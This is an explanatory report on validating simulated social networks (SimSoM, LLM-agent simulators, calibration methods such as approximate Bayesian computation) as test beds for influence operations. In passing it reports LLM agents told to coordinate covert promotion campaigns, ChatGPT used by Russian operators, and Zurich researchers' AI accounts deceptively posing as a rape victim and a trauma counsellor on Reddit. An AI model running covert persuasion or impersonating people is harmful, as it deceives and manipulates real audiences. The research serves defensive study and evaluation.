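# Validating simulated social networks as test environments for AI-driven influence operations

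## Simulated networks, influence operations and the question of validation

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many individual agents interact, producing collective patterns. In models of social media, the agents represent users who post and reshare messages, and researchers observe what spreads. In older models, each agent follows a fixed rule. In many models built since 2023, a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, writes the agent's posts and picks its actions. Researchers now use both kinds to study influence operations, which are organised and usually concealed efforts to shift what an audience believes or does. A common check is to compare a simulation's output with data from a real platform. It is an open question how much researchers can infer from a good match about how real people would react to a campaign.

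### What an agent-based model of information spread contains

SimSoM, a model from Indiana University, is simple enough to examine in detail. *Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2023) uses it to study how inauthentic accounts degrade the content that circulates on a platform. Each agent is an account, and messages travel from accounts to their followers through a follow graph. Truong and colleagues took their graph from Twitter data. It has 10,006 accounts, each following about 180 others. Other modellers generate the graph artificially. *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (2023), which extends SimSoM, starts with three connected agents and adds more until there are 1,000. New agents are more likely to follow accounts that already have many followers. The program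 then links agents to friends of their friends until the network is as tightly clustered as a large sample of Twitter.

Each agent also has a feed, which holds the 15 most recent messages that the accounts it follows have posted or reshared. Time moves in steps. At each step one agent becomes active, and with probability one half (a figure taken from English-language tweets) it posts something new. Otherwise it reshares a message from its feed, and here the sharing rule comes in. The chance of selecting a message is

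appeal × engagement × recency, divided by the sum of the same product over every message in the feed.

Appeal is a number between 0 and 1 assigned when the message is created. Engagement is the number of times the agent's friends have shared the message. Recency starts at 1 and decays with the message's age *t* in the feed, as exp(−0.4 × *t*^0.4).

Suppose an agent follows three accounts and has a feed that holds only three messages. All three accounts have shared message B, but only one has shared A and only one has shared C. Message C is very appealing but old.

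| Message | Appeal | Engagement | Age | Recency | Product | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 19% |
| B | 0.2 | 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 58% |
| C | 0.8 | 1 | 32 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 23% |

The program draws a message at random with these odds. If it draws B, the message enters the feeds of the agent's followers and replaces the oldest message in any feed that is full. For each of those followers, the number of times their friends have shared B rises by one. Then another agent becomes active. A cascade is the set of shares that descend from one original post. Most cascades in SimSoM stay tiny, while a few grow very large.

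If message A instead comes from an inauthentic account whose operator has given it the maximum appeal of 1, rather than 0.2, its chance of selection rises from 19% to 54%. Agents in this model have no opinions that could change, so this higher chance of selection is their only response to a campaign. Truong and colleagues therefore measure harm by comparing the average quality score of the messages that authentic agents see with the average in a run without inauthentic accounts. When each authentic agent has a 10% chance of following each inauthentic one, average quality falls to less than half of its level in that run.

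### When a language model makes the choices

Messages in SimSoM contain no text, and the modeller assigns each one a number for its appeal, so the model cannot show whether one argument would spread further than another. Language-model agents remove that restriction because they read and write text. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) describes their usual components: a persona with traits such as age, politics and personality, which the researcher writes, generates or derives from data; a memory of past interactions; and often a planning module. A prompt replaces the sharing formula. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), for instance, simulated users browse a feed of real posts from X and choose whether to like, comment, repost or follow.

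The follow graph, the feed rule and the clock are still ordinary code, but there is no longer a sharing rule that anyone can read. Nobody can write down why a language-model agent reshared B, and the same prompt may produce a different choice on the next run. Larooij and Törnberg list this opacity as one reason language models may make agent-based models harder to validate, even as the agents' behaviour looks more human.

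Some of these simulations also give agents beliefs, though the language model does not necessarily decide how the beliefs move. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, present a system that has run with up to 100,000 agents and in which one can follow a single message the whole way:

1. An agent playing a campaign operator proposes a post, and the program checks that the operator may publish it.
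2. The post goes onto the simulated platform, where a feed or search rule may make it visible to an agent playing an ordinary civilian.
3. If the civilian encounters the post in a way that meets the study's criteria, the system logs an exposure.
4. An automated judge rates that exposure.
5. A fixed rule, which the researchers set before the run, turns the rating into a change in one of the civilian's numbers, such as trust in a source. The change may be zero.

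Afterwards the researchers compare the run with a matched one that has no operators. The extra movement towards the campaign's goal in the run with operators is the simulated treatment effect. This effect depends heavily on the rule in step 5, which is the researchers' assumption about how people update.

### Influence operations, and why anyone would simulate them

Companies that remove influence operations define them in similar terms. Facebook's *Threat Report* defines them as "coordinated efforts to manipulate or corrupt public debate for a strategic goal". Meta's *Q4 2024 Adversarial threat report* describes a narrower class, coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which fake accounts are central. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) stresses that the people behind the effort hide who they are or what they want.

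The OpenAI case also shows how little an investigator may learn about a real campaign. Operators in Russia used ChatGPT to write posts promoting a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute, whose website consisted largely of copied academic work. OpenAI could read the operators' requests to ChatGPT but could not determine how a handful of real people in Israel, who may have represented the institute at conferences, were connected to the operators. To assess the campaign's effects, OpenAI had view counts, which were mostly low, and follower counts, which were generally 10,000 to 20,000 for each of the operation's Telegram channels. These counts don't show whether any readers changed their minds.

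Researchers usually don't know who belonged to a campaign or how it affected its audience, which are the two facts they most want. To identify members, they often fall back on lists of accounts that platforms have suspended. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) point out in *TeleTwin* that these lists are incomplete and biased towards accounts the platforms already know how to find.

The obvious remedy, running a campaign on the public and measuring the result, would require deceiving people. In 2025 it emerged that researchers at the University of Zurich had done something close to this on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Over four months their AI accounts posted 1,783 comments, by The Decoder's count, without the users' knowledge. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that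 the accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The forum's moderators complained, the university formally warned the principal investigator, and the team gave up publishing the results. The experiment tested only how persuasive individual comments were, in a forum where people ask to be persuaded. A trial of a whole covert campaign, aimed at people who had not invited persuasion, would need much more deception.

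A synthetic network avoids both difficulties. No real people see the messages, and the researcher knows which accounts belong to the campaign because the researcher put them there. DARPA's *SocialSim*, a US military research programme that has since ended, aimed to simulate the spread of online information accurately and at scale. According to DARPA, the existing practice was for small teams of experts to speculate about how information might spread, with unknown accuracy.

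### Verification, calibration and validation

A simulation's accuracy can be just as unknown unless somebody checks it, and checking involves separate tasks that are easy to confuse. *Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2013) gives the standard terms for two of them. Verification means checking that the program correctly implements the model its designers intended. If SimSoM's code failed to drop old messages from full feeds, it would fail verification, even if its output looked realistic.

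Mistakes in a study can make a model appear to match reality when it does not. *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019), an early version of the SimSoM paper, describes an earlier article that used the model to explain why true and false news were about equally popular on Facebook. That article was retracted because of an error in its analysis. The model turned out to be unable to produce equal popularity without inauthentic accounts.

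Calibration means setting a model's parameters so that its output fits chosen data. Truong and colleagues set the rarity of highly appealing messages so that their model would produce a broad spread of reshare counts like the one on real networks, where few messages go viral. (Fitting several such patterns together is called pattern-oriented modelling.) A pattern used to choose the parameters is weak evidence that the model is right, since the modeller would have picked other values if the pattern had not appeared.

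Validation means checking whether a model is accurate enough for a stated use, and it requires evidence that was not used to fit the model. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built their simulation of Telegram channels from messages sent from March to May 2025 and reserved those from June to August, a period that included a war between Iran and Israel, for testing.

The words "for a stated use" are important in that definition. Sargent insists that a model has no general validity. Its builders should specify at the outset which outputs matter and how accurate they must be, then judge the model separately for each question they want to use it to answer. A model may also be valid under some conditions but not others. SimSoM might predict cascade sizes well, but it can't predict how anyone will vote because it doesn't represent voting.

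### Three uses of a test environment

In this field, a test environment is a simulated platform on which researchers can measure a campaign, a detector or a defence without exposing real users. They can use it to answer at least three questions, each with different requirements for the simulation.

One question is whether an AI system can carry out a campaign. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, placed 10 operator agents among 40 ordinary ones and told the operators to promote a candidate and a hashtag. The operators coordinated almost as much when they only knew who their teammates were as when they deliberated and voted on strategy. Because the study is about language-model agents, the operators do not have to imitate anything for this purpose, but the platform around them has to offer roughly the opportunities that a real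 one would.

Researchers can also use a simulated network to measure whether a detector finds the campaign. They plant accounts or channels of known membership, then count how many the detector catches and how many innocent ones it flags. This test doesn't require anyone in the simulation to be persuaded, but the ordinary traffic must resemble real traffic because the detector has to distinguish it from the campaign.

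The most demanding use is measuring whether an audience is influenced, because the simulated users must react as people would. Orlando and colleagues do this in part when they count how many of the 40 ordinary agents adopt the hashtag. Olejnik and colleagues make it their central measurement, but state that their figure is internal to the simulator and "does not estimate real-world persuasion". *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) similarly limits its findings to the agent system it tested, "not human behavior".

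### The certification argument

Some studies go further and use simulated audiences to learn about real ones. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the hope of replicating social media dynamics on a computer and testing policies before deployment. Researchers need some reason to trust that a simulation applies to real audiences, and platform data are the most readily available evidence. Lou and colleagues found it "hard to imagine ethical experiments that could validate" their predictions, so they compared the model's output with existing Facebook and Twitter records of how popular good and bad information became and how human sharing grew with sharing by bots.

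Written out in full, the inference from a match with platform data to the accuracy of a simulated response has three premises. It is the certification argument:

1. The simulation reproduces chosen patterns of platform data.
2. It does so through mechanisms close enough to the real ones.
3. Those mechanisms still hold when the input is a new AI-generated campaign.

Therefore the simulated response to the campaign approximates the real one.

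For SimSoM, premise 1 would be that the model produces cascades of the sizes seen on Twitter. Premise 2 would be that people choose what to share by something like appeal, engagement and recency, in roughly the proportions the model assumes. Premise 3 would be that they keep choosing this way when the posts come from a network of AI-run accounts unlike anything in the data behind the model. For a simulation with language-model agents, the premises are the same, except that the mechanism in premise 2 is whatever the language model computes from its persona and feed.

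The conclusion is that the simulated treatment effect, the difference between a run with the campaign and one without it, is close to the difference the campaign would make among real people. How close it must be depends on the intended use, and by Sargent's standard the researchers should set that figure before they build the model.

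## Calibrating a model to several patterns at once

The first premise of the certification argument, that a simulation reproduces chosen patterns of platform data, is easy to satisfy when the modeller picks one pattern and can adjust several parameters. SimSoM's builders fitted their model to the distribution of reshare counts on real networks, but another team could probably have tuned a model with a different sharing rule to give the same distribution. Ecologists had the same problem with simulated animal populations, and some began to require that a model match several patterns at once.

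### How pattern-oriented modelling works

Grimm, Revilla and colleagues called this strategy pattern-oriented modelling in *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems* (2005). They drew it from ecology but proposed it for any system of many interacting agents, including financial markets and cities, because modellers had no general framework for designing and testing simulations of them. The idea is that observed patterns carry information about how a system works inside. In *Post-Hoc Pattern-Oriented Testing and Tuning of an Existing Large Model* (2012), Topping, Dalkvist and Grimm describe three decisions that modellers can use these patterns to make.

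The model should include whatever would allow the patterns to appear. For example, a modeller who wants to reproduce posts spreading faster in the evening on a platform needs a model with a time of day, which SimSoM lacks.

Patterns also help the modeller choose between rival sub-models, which are alternative versions of one process, such as how an agent decides what to reshare. The modeller tries each version in the full model and rejects it unless the model reproduces every pattern. For example, a sharing rule that ignores engagement might reproduce cascade sizes but not how quickly posts gather shares.

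When some parameter values are unknown, the modeller generates many parameter sets, each a complete list of values, runs the model with each set, and discards any set whose output doesn't match every pattern. The test for a match is often simple, such as whether an output falls within a given range. The modeller then uses all the remaining sets, not just the best one, to study the question the model is meant to answer.

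A pattern that many parameter sets can reproduce constrains a model only weakly, but several such patterns together can constrain it more than one strong pattern. Topping and colleagues give the example of small mammals whose numbers rise and fall in cycles of several years. More than one mechanism could produce these cycles, but less striking patterns help to distinguish the mechanisms, such as how the cycles change with latitude or the type of predator, or how animals behave when the population is dense. With well-chosen parameters, a wrong mechanism may reproduce the cycles, but it is much less likely to reproduce the behaviour of individuals as well, because parameter values that improve the match at one level tend to worsen it at another. On a social platform, the corresponding levels would be the single user, the cascade and the whole network.

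### The field vole model

Topping and colleagues tried the method on a simulation of individual field voles that hold territories, breed, move and die in a detailed farmed landscape. Researchers had used the model for about a decade, partly to study the effects of pesticides, without formally testing it against data. The team adjusted 17 parameters to fit four sets of patterns from field studies.

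| Patterns | Requirement | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Sex ratio on two dates, density of females, and age structure of each sex (Finland, 1968) | Ratios and density within 2%; age structure as close as possible | Density 0.4% too high; sex ratios off by 2.1% and 1.3% |
| 22 densities, by habitat and season | Average error below about 0.5 on a natural-log scale | Average error 0.4, a factor of about 1.5 |
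| Distances that voles moved between trappings and from their birthplace (Sweden) | Within the field study's margins, or within limits the team set | All met |
| Population cycles: stable, less stable and irregular | Produce each kind by changing predators and landscape | Stable cycles and irregular fluctuations both appeared |

Some of these tests were passed on lenient terms. The longest movements of simulated males averaged 41.9 metres, almost 50% more than the 28.6 metres measured in the field, but the field figure had a margin of 19 metres either way. The team also accepted a sex ratio that slightly missed its limit. The cycles depended mostly on predators and landscape, so matching them did little to narrow the values of the 17 vole parameters.

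Two sets of patterns conflicted. The team first placed the voles in a simple block of good habitat and matched the Finnish age and sex data very well. With the same parameters, densities across the varied Danish landscape were "completely unacceptable". The main cause was a wrong value for how often voles die while dispersing, a value that had little effect in the simple block. A modeller with only the Finnish data would have kept it and reported an excellent fit. The team rebuilt the Finnish island from satellite imagery and tourist descriptions, then refitted the model until it satisfied both sets. The model lost some accuracy, with the error in male age structure rising from 0.088 in the best separate fit to 0.298 in the accepted one.

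Several rules changed during calibration. For example, dispersing voles ran an extra risk of death, and an older male could evict a younger one only if the age gap was large enough. But the rebuilt map was partly guesswork, and Topping and colleagues warn that errors in such a reconstruction can end up in the fitted parameters.

Male voles sometimes kill the young of other males, and the team could change the probability of this without affecting the model's fit to any pattern. They kept infanticide in the model because biologists know it happens and it may matter in other uses, such as genetic studies. The four sets of patterns therefore provide no evidence about whether the model handles it correctly. A social network model could have the same problem if a parameter affected how users respond to a coordinated campaign but had no visible effect on everyday traffic.

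The close matches in the table are to data that the team used to fit the model, so they don't validate it. For validation, Schulze, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Based Modelling of Social-Ecological Systems*, prefer patterns that the modellers didn't know about during development. The vole study has a little evidence from outside the fit. The team let the parameters for territory size and minimum breeding age vary freely, and the fitted values were close to published ones.

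### When another pattern adds nothing

How much a set of patterns tests a model depends on how the patterns are related. Suppose a modeller draws 1,000 parameter sets and checks three patterns. On their own, 20% of the sets pass the first pattern, 25% pass the second and 30% pass the third. If passing one pattern makes no difference to the chance of passing another, the number of survivors falls as follows:

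- after the first pattern, 1,000 × 0.20 = 200 sets
- after the second, 200 × 0.25 = 50 sets
- after the third, 50 × 0.30 = 15 sets

Now suppose that the third pattern follows from the first. Every set that passes the first check also passes the third, so the third removes nothing and 50 sets remain. A paper could still report that the model reproduces three patterns, although it passed only two tests and more than three times as many parameter sets remain as readers would expect after three. This can easily happen with platform data. If the number of posts is fixed, for example, the average number of reshares per post determines the total number of reshares, so matching both is no harder than matching one.

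Patterns can also conflict. If the sets that pass the first two patterns pass the third less often than other sets, fewer than 15 remain, and perhaps none. Roughly this happened with the voles' age structure and densities, and the conflict led the team to the faulty mortality value.

A modeller can tell which case applies without extra runs by recording which patterns each parameter set passes. In the example, 30% of all 1,000 sets pass the third pattern in either case. Among the 50 sets that pass the other two patterns, 30% pass the third if the patterns are independent, and all of them pass it if the third follows from the first. This second pass rate shows how much the third pattern contributed, and researchers could report it alongside the number of patterns.

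Topping and colleagues nevertheless argue that patterns should not be wholly independent. If each pattern responded to its own parameter, a modeller could adjust the parameters one at a time until everything matched, so even an excellent fit would be no reason to trust the model's rules. Sex ratio, mortality and age structure in voles all result from the same births, deaths and movements, so a single set of rules has to reproduce all three at once.

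This doesn't contradict the arithmetic above, because narrowing the parameters and testing the rules are different tasks. Independent patterns rule out more parameter sets. But when every pattern has its own parameter, some set will fit almost any data, so the fit hardly tests the rules. The best patterns for testing the rules arise from shared mechanisms in the model but don't follow automatically from one another.

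### Approximate Bayesian computation

The vole team chose its pass marks by judgement and describes one of them as arbitrary. It also adjusted parameters largely by hand, so it could not say which other settings might have fitted equally well. Approximate Bayesian computation searches parameter settings more systematically.

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters that expresses which values are plausible before anyone looks at the data. It then uses the data to turn the prior into a posterior, which expresses what is plausible afterwards. The usual calculation requires the likelihood, the probability that the model would produce the observed data with given parameter values. In an agent-based model, a huge number of different histories can lead to the same data, and adding up their probabilities is rarely feasible. Running the model is feasible,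 however, and the simplest form of approximate Bayesian computation, rejection, needs nothing more:

1. Draw a parameter set from the prior.
2. Run the simulation with it.
3. Reduce the output to a few summary statistics, such as an average or a count.
4. Compute the distance between these statistics and the same statistics from the real data.
5. Keep the parameter set if the distance is no greater than a chosen tolerance, and discard it otherwise.
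6. Repeat many times. The sets that remain approximate a sample from the posterior.

*Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Sunnåker, Busetto and colleagues, 2013) traces the procedure to a thought experiment that the statistician Donald Rubin described in 1984. Geneticists later turned it into a working method for reconstructing the ancestry of DNA samples.

With several statistics, a common choice of distance is

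d = √( Σ wₖ × [(sₖ − sₖ*) / σₖ]² ), and the modeller keeps the parameter set if d ≤ ε.

Here sₖ is the value of statistic *k* in the simulation, sₖ* is its value in the real data, σₖ is how much the statistic typically varies between runs, wₖ is the weight the modeller gives it, and ε is the tolerance. Modellers usually rescale the statistics so that they contribute equally to the distance (Lintusaari, Gutmann and colleagues, 2016, *Fundamentals and Recent Developments in Approximate Bayesian Computation*).

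Suppose, for example, that two statistics each have a weight of 1. One is the share of posts that nobody reshares, which typically varies by 0.1 between runs. The other is the size of the largest cascade, which varies by 800.

| | Share never reshared | Largest cascade | Distance without rescaling | Distance with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0.70 | 4,000 | | |
| Set A | 0.40 | 4,050 | 50 | 3.0 |
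| Set B | 0.69 | 4,400 | 400 | 0.5 |

Without rescaling, set A looks far better, although it is badly wrong about the share of posts that don't spread. This error barely affects the raw distance because shares are much smaller numbers than cascade sizes. With rescaling and a tolerance of 1, the modeller keeps set B and discards set A. Raising the weight on the largest cascade from 1 to 5 would increase B's distance to 1.1, so the modeller would discard it too. Choosing weights means judging which errors matter, and for a test environment that choice should depend on the intended use.

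The choice of statistics matters just as much. Lintusaari and colleagues estimated how fast tuberculosis spreads in a simulated outbreak for which they could also compute the exact posterior, and they compared two summaries of the same data. Using the number of distinct strains relative to the sample size, they recovered that posterior almost perfectly. Using a measure of genetic diversity, their estimates of the transmission rate were too high and too uncertain, even when they accepted only exact matches on that measure, because it discards information that a stricter tolerance cannot restore.

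The tolerance sets the trade-off between accuracy and computing time. If it is so large that every parameter set passes, the data have no effect and the result is just the prior. If it is zero, almost nothing passes. In the tuberculosis example, which had only one unknown parameter and a sample of 20 patients, 20 million simulations produced 40,000 exact matches, or 0.2%. Some modellers avoid choosing a number by keeping a fixed proportion of the runs, those closest to the data, as in *An automatic adaptive method to combine summary statistics in approximate Bayesian computation*. However, this method always accepts some runs, so it produces parameter estimates even when the model is poor and the best 1% of runs are all far from the data.

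Sunnåker and colleagues report that accuracy and stability appear to fall rapidly as the number of statistics grows. A close match on ten statistics is much rarer than a close match on two, so the modeller has to loosen the tolerance, which weakens the test on all ten. Pattern-oriented modellers favour many patterns, but they usually apply each as a separate, fairly loose pass-or-fail test. In both methods, a new statistic is worth adding only if it provides information that the others don't.

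### Getting by with fewer runs

Rejection wastes most of its computing time, and much recent work tries to reduce the waste. *Improving Policy-Oriented Agent-Based Modeling with History Matching* (O'Gara, Kerr and colleagues, 2025) recalibrates Covasim, a model that governments used during the COVID-19 pandemic. This version has 225,000 agents representing the 2.25 million residents of the Seattle area. A run takes about 30 seconds, so trying all 2.56 million combinations on a grid of four parameters would have taken about two and a half years.

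O'Gara and colleagues ran the model at a small number of points and fitted an emulator, a statistical approximation that predicts the model's output elsewhere in minutes. They then used history matching, which rules out parameter sets that are unlikely to fit. For each output, they calculated an implausibility:

|observed value − emulator's prediction| / √(emulator variance + model discrepancy + observation error)

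At first they discarded every set whose mismatch score was 3 or more on even one output. After four rounds, with stricter cutoffs towards the end, 21,114 sets remained, or 0.82% of the original grid. They then applied approximate Bayesian computation to this region. Both steps together took 5,300 runs, compared with more than 100,000 in an earlier calibration of the same model.

The rounds also illustrate how related patterns overlap, so ten measurements of one epidemic are far from ten independent tests. The first round used eight outputs, all counts of diagnoses, deaths or infections on particular dates, and left 7.2% of the grid. The second added two outputs of the same sort, with a retrained emulator and the same cutoff, and still left 5.6%.

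Model discrepancy, the middle term under the square root, stands for the mismatch that would remain even with the best parameters. O'Gara and colleagues set it to zero because earlier runs had matched the data. Few builders of simulated social networks could justify setting it to zero, and a larger value would make the filter reject fewer parameter settings.

Neural posterior estimation learns from every run, including those that rejection would discard. The modeller trains a neural network on pairs of parameter sets and simulated outputs to estimate, from an output, a probability distribution over the parameters that may have produced it. The modeller then gives the network the real data. Zhang, Li and Tang (2026), in *Simulation-Efficient Double-Flow Neural Posterior Estimation for Agent-Based Models*, added a second network that generates artificial training examples. On a model of asset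 prices for which they could compute a good reference answer, they needed 90% fewer runs of the model than the standard method and came closer to that answer on average. The benefit varied with the share of artificial examples, and an asset-pricing model is much simpler than a simulated social network.

In *G-Sim* (2025), a language model proposes the structure of a simulator, and a calibration algorithm then fits the parameters, because language models are often unreliable at precise quantitative estimates.

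A faster search doesn't help if the data cannot distinguish between parameter values. *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model* (2025) examines this problem in a well-known model of opinion change, where people influence each other only if their views are already close. Even when a model's parameters have unique correct values in theory, the available data may not be enough to determine them.

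Calibration can also work as intended on a model that is wrong. In *Testing, not presuming, adequacy*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated the customers of a Japanese retailer of second-hand luxury goods. They split the market into four parts by whether people bought in shops or online and whether they lived in Japan. In trials on simulated data, where they knew the true parameters, their method recovered most of them well. To test whether the simulator could produce anything like the real purchases, they then measured how far the real data lay from the centre of the simulated outputs. In all four parts of the market, that distance was 1.6 to 1.8 times the limit within which 95% of simulations fall.

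The most persistent error was in the average price level of purchases. After Shao and colleagues added a parameter to correct it, the real data still fell outside the limit, at 1.1 to 1.5 times the allowed distance. If they had simply kept the closest few per cent of runs, they would have obtained parameter estimates for all four parts without any warning that the model did not fit. This kind of check takes little extra work once the runs exist, and it is directly relevant to the first premise of the certification argument.

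### Prompts as parameters

All of these methods assume that parameters are numbers. A modeller can draw a number from a range and expect 0.40 and 0.41 to give similar results. Language-model agents have some numerical parameters, such as how many past posts they can see, but their behaviour also depends on the wording of the persona, the order of the instructions and the language model itself. These choices act as parameters because changing them changes the output, but they have no natural scale. For example, there is no midpoint between a persona in bullet points and the same persona in prose. Nobody knows how to draw a prompt at random from all the reasonable ones, so in practice a prior over prompts is a list of those the researcher thought of. An emulator predicts results from those at nearby parameter values, so it is little help with choices that have no scale.

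Rewording a persona can greatly change how agents behave. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Agents running on GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with a plainly worded persona and 23.0% with a more descriptive version of the same persona. The largest gap across the formats tested was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

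Ye and colleagues also built a small social network of 100 agents with fixed political stances, who posted, replied and reposted over 15 rounds. They measured stance assortativity, agents' tendency to interact with others who hold similar views. The table shows how much this measure changed after each alteration to the simulation.

| Alteration | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
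|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona in prose instead of bullet points | 0.194 | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0.023 |
| How often agents are active | 0.068 | 0.103 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| How much agents remember | 0.009 | 0.063 | 0.080 | 0.092 |

With GPT-5.2, rewriting the persona had almost three times the effect of changing how often agents were active. With Claude Haiku 4.5, rewriting the persona had no detectable effect. Researchers therefore can't use one language model to determine which parts of the prompt need calibrating in another.

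Testing a prompt on one agent at a time can also give a misleading estimate of how much its wording matters. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two wordings changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 percentage points against opponents that followed fixed strategies, but by 75 points when two language-model agents played each other. Interaction also increased the effect for Claude and Gemini but slightly reduced it for DeepSeek.

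Perhaps the most workable approach is to treat each combination of prompt and language model as a rival sub-model, as in pattern-oriented modelling. The researcher would run the full simulation with each combination and reject any that does not reproduce every pattern. It would also be important to report how many combinations were tried, because a team that rewrites its prompt thirty times until the cascades look right has calibrated the model to cascades, even if its paper lists no fitted parameters. Shao and colleagues, drawing on Larooij and Törnberg's review, describe calibration in this field as largely this kind of prompt engineering, aimed at making the output look plausible.

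New versions of a language model make calibration more work. An estimator trained on one version of a simulator can become inaccurate when the simulator changes. In *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models*, Zhang, Li and Tang (2026) found that further training on the new version often helps, although none of their four ways of doing it was consistently the most accurate. They worked with economic models, but replacing the language model behind every agent would be the same type of change, and possibly a much bigger one.

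The computing power needed to run the simulations limits this kind of calibration. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) used a classic model of residential segregation, in which agents move house if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. They had a language model count similar neighbours for just one agent, on a grid with room for 400. The overall results didn't change, but the simulation became much slower. The smallest language models, which would have needed the least computing power, sometimes couldn't tell similar neighbours from different ones.

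Ye and colleagues' network has 100 agents and 15 rounds, so each run can involve up to 1,500 decisions. Calibrating it for just one prompt, with 1,000 parameter sets and ten runs of each, the minimum that the vole team found necessary, could take 15 million calls to a language model.

Shao and colleagues avoided the expense by using a language model only once, to write a shopping profile for each type of customer. An ordinary program then drew purchases from the stored profiles, which made thousands of runs practical. This works for shoppers who choose from a fixed list of brands, but an agent that draws from a stored profile cannot respond to the wording of a campaign post. Researchers who want to measure that response have to call the model during the simulation, so they can try far fewer parameter sets.

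## Matching the known regularities of online spread

Researchers have to choose which patterns a simulated network should match, whatever method they use to calibrate it. They usually pick from a short list of stylised facts, regularities that recur across many datasets. A match on these facts is the usual evidence for the first premise of the certification argument. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard the facts are to reproduce.

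### What spread looks like on real platforms

The best-known regularity is that most posts barely spread and a few spread very widely. *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) traced about a billion cascades on Twitter from July 2011 to June 2012. Each began when someone posted a link to a news story, video, picture or petition. The average cascade contained 1.3 posts, counting the original, and about one in 4,000 reached 100 posts. Such distributions are called heavy-tailed because very large values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve.

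Cascades are also shallow. Around 99% of the posts in the Twitter data were originals or reshares by the original poster's immediate followers. *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (Goldstein, Watts and Goel, 2012) found very similar patterns in seven online domains, including networked games. *Exploring the Complex Pattern of Information Spreading in Online Blog Communities* reconstructed 880,195 blog cascades and found that both size and depth followed power laws. In a power law with an exponent of 2, for example, cascades ten times as large are a hundred times rarer.

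Two cascades of the same size can have very different shapes. Goel and colleagues measure shape by structural virality, the average number of steps between any two posts in the cascade. If four people reshare a post directly from its author, the author is one step from each of them and they are two steps from each other, so the average over the ten pairs is 1.6. If the post instead passes along a chain from one person to the next, the average is 2.0. As a cascade grows, the average stays close to 2 for a pure broadcast but keeps rising for a chain. Even among picture and video cascades with 10,000 or more reposts, the median was below 3, so most very popular posts spread mainly through a few accounts with huge followings. Petitions, with a median between 7 and 8, spread more from person to person.

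Activity is very unequal too. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025) studied the technology forum on Voat, a site similar to Reddit. In a typical 30-day period, the most active 1% of users wrote about 30% of the opening posts. The forum also had a core–periphery structure, in which a small, densely connected group is surrounded by users who mostly interact with it. About 5% of the connected users belonged to the core.

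Other items on the list are less dependable. *Influence Cascades* describes an analysis of blog posts that found a weekly rhythm but not the bursts of activity that modellers often expect. Clustering by opinion, the tendency of users to interact with people who agree with them, is often seen in political debates. *Finding polarized communities and tracking information diffusion on Twitter*, for example, follows tweets within and between communities during Ireland's abortion referendum. But its measured strength depends on how researchers assign opinions to users and which interactions they count, so simulations have no standard figure to match.

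Network structure also varies with the topic. *Constructing a Dataset to Support Agent-Based Modeling of Online Interactions* (Sittar, Češnovar and colleagues, 2026) compared Reddit discussions on three topics. Climate discussions formed dense networks, COVID-19 discussions were sparse and mostly one-directional, and technology discussions were organised around a few hubs. A simulation that matches a technology forum may therefore have the wrong structure for testing a campaign about vaccines.

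### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Researchers can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance to measure how closely a simulation matches a distribution. It is the largest gap, at any cascade size, between the two distributions' cumulative shares, such as the share of cascades with no more than nine posts. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

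The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the shares in every category and adds up the differences:

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the real share in category *i*, qᵢ is the simulated share, and mᵢ is the average of the two. It also runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a modeller compares two simulations with real data on cascade size:

| Posts in cascade | Real data | Simulation A | Simulation B |
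|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 2–9 | 9% | 10% | 18% |
| 10–99 | 0.9% | 0% | 1.8% |
| 100 or more | 0.1% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from real data | | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence from real data | | 0.005 | 0.014 |

For simulation A, the largest gap is at nine posts, where the cumulative shares are 99% and 100%. For simulation B, it is at one post, where they are 90% and 80%. Both measures favour A, although no cascade in A exceeds nine posts. Simulation B does produce large cascades, though too many of them. B is probably the better model for studying influence operations, where the rare post that reaches a huge audience may matter most. The modeller would have to compare the largest cascades separately to see this.

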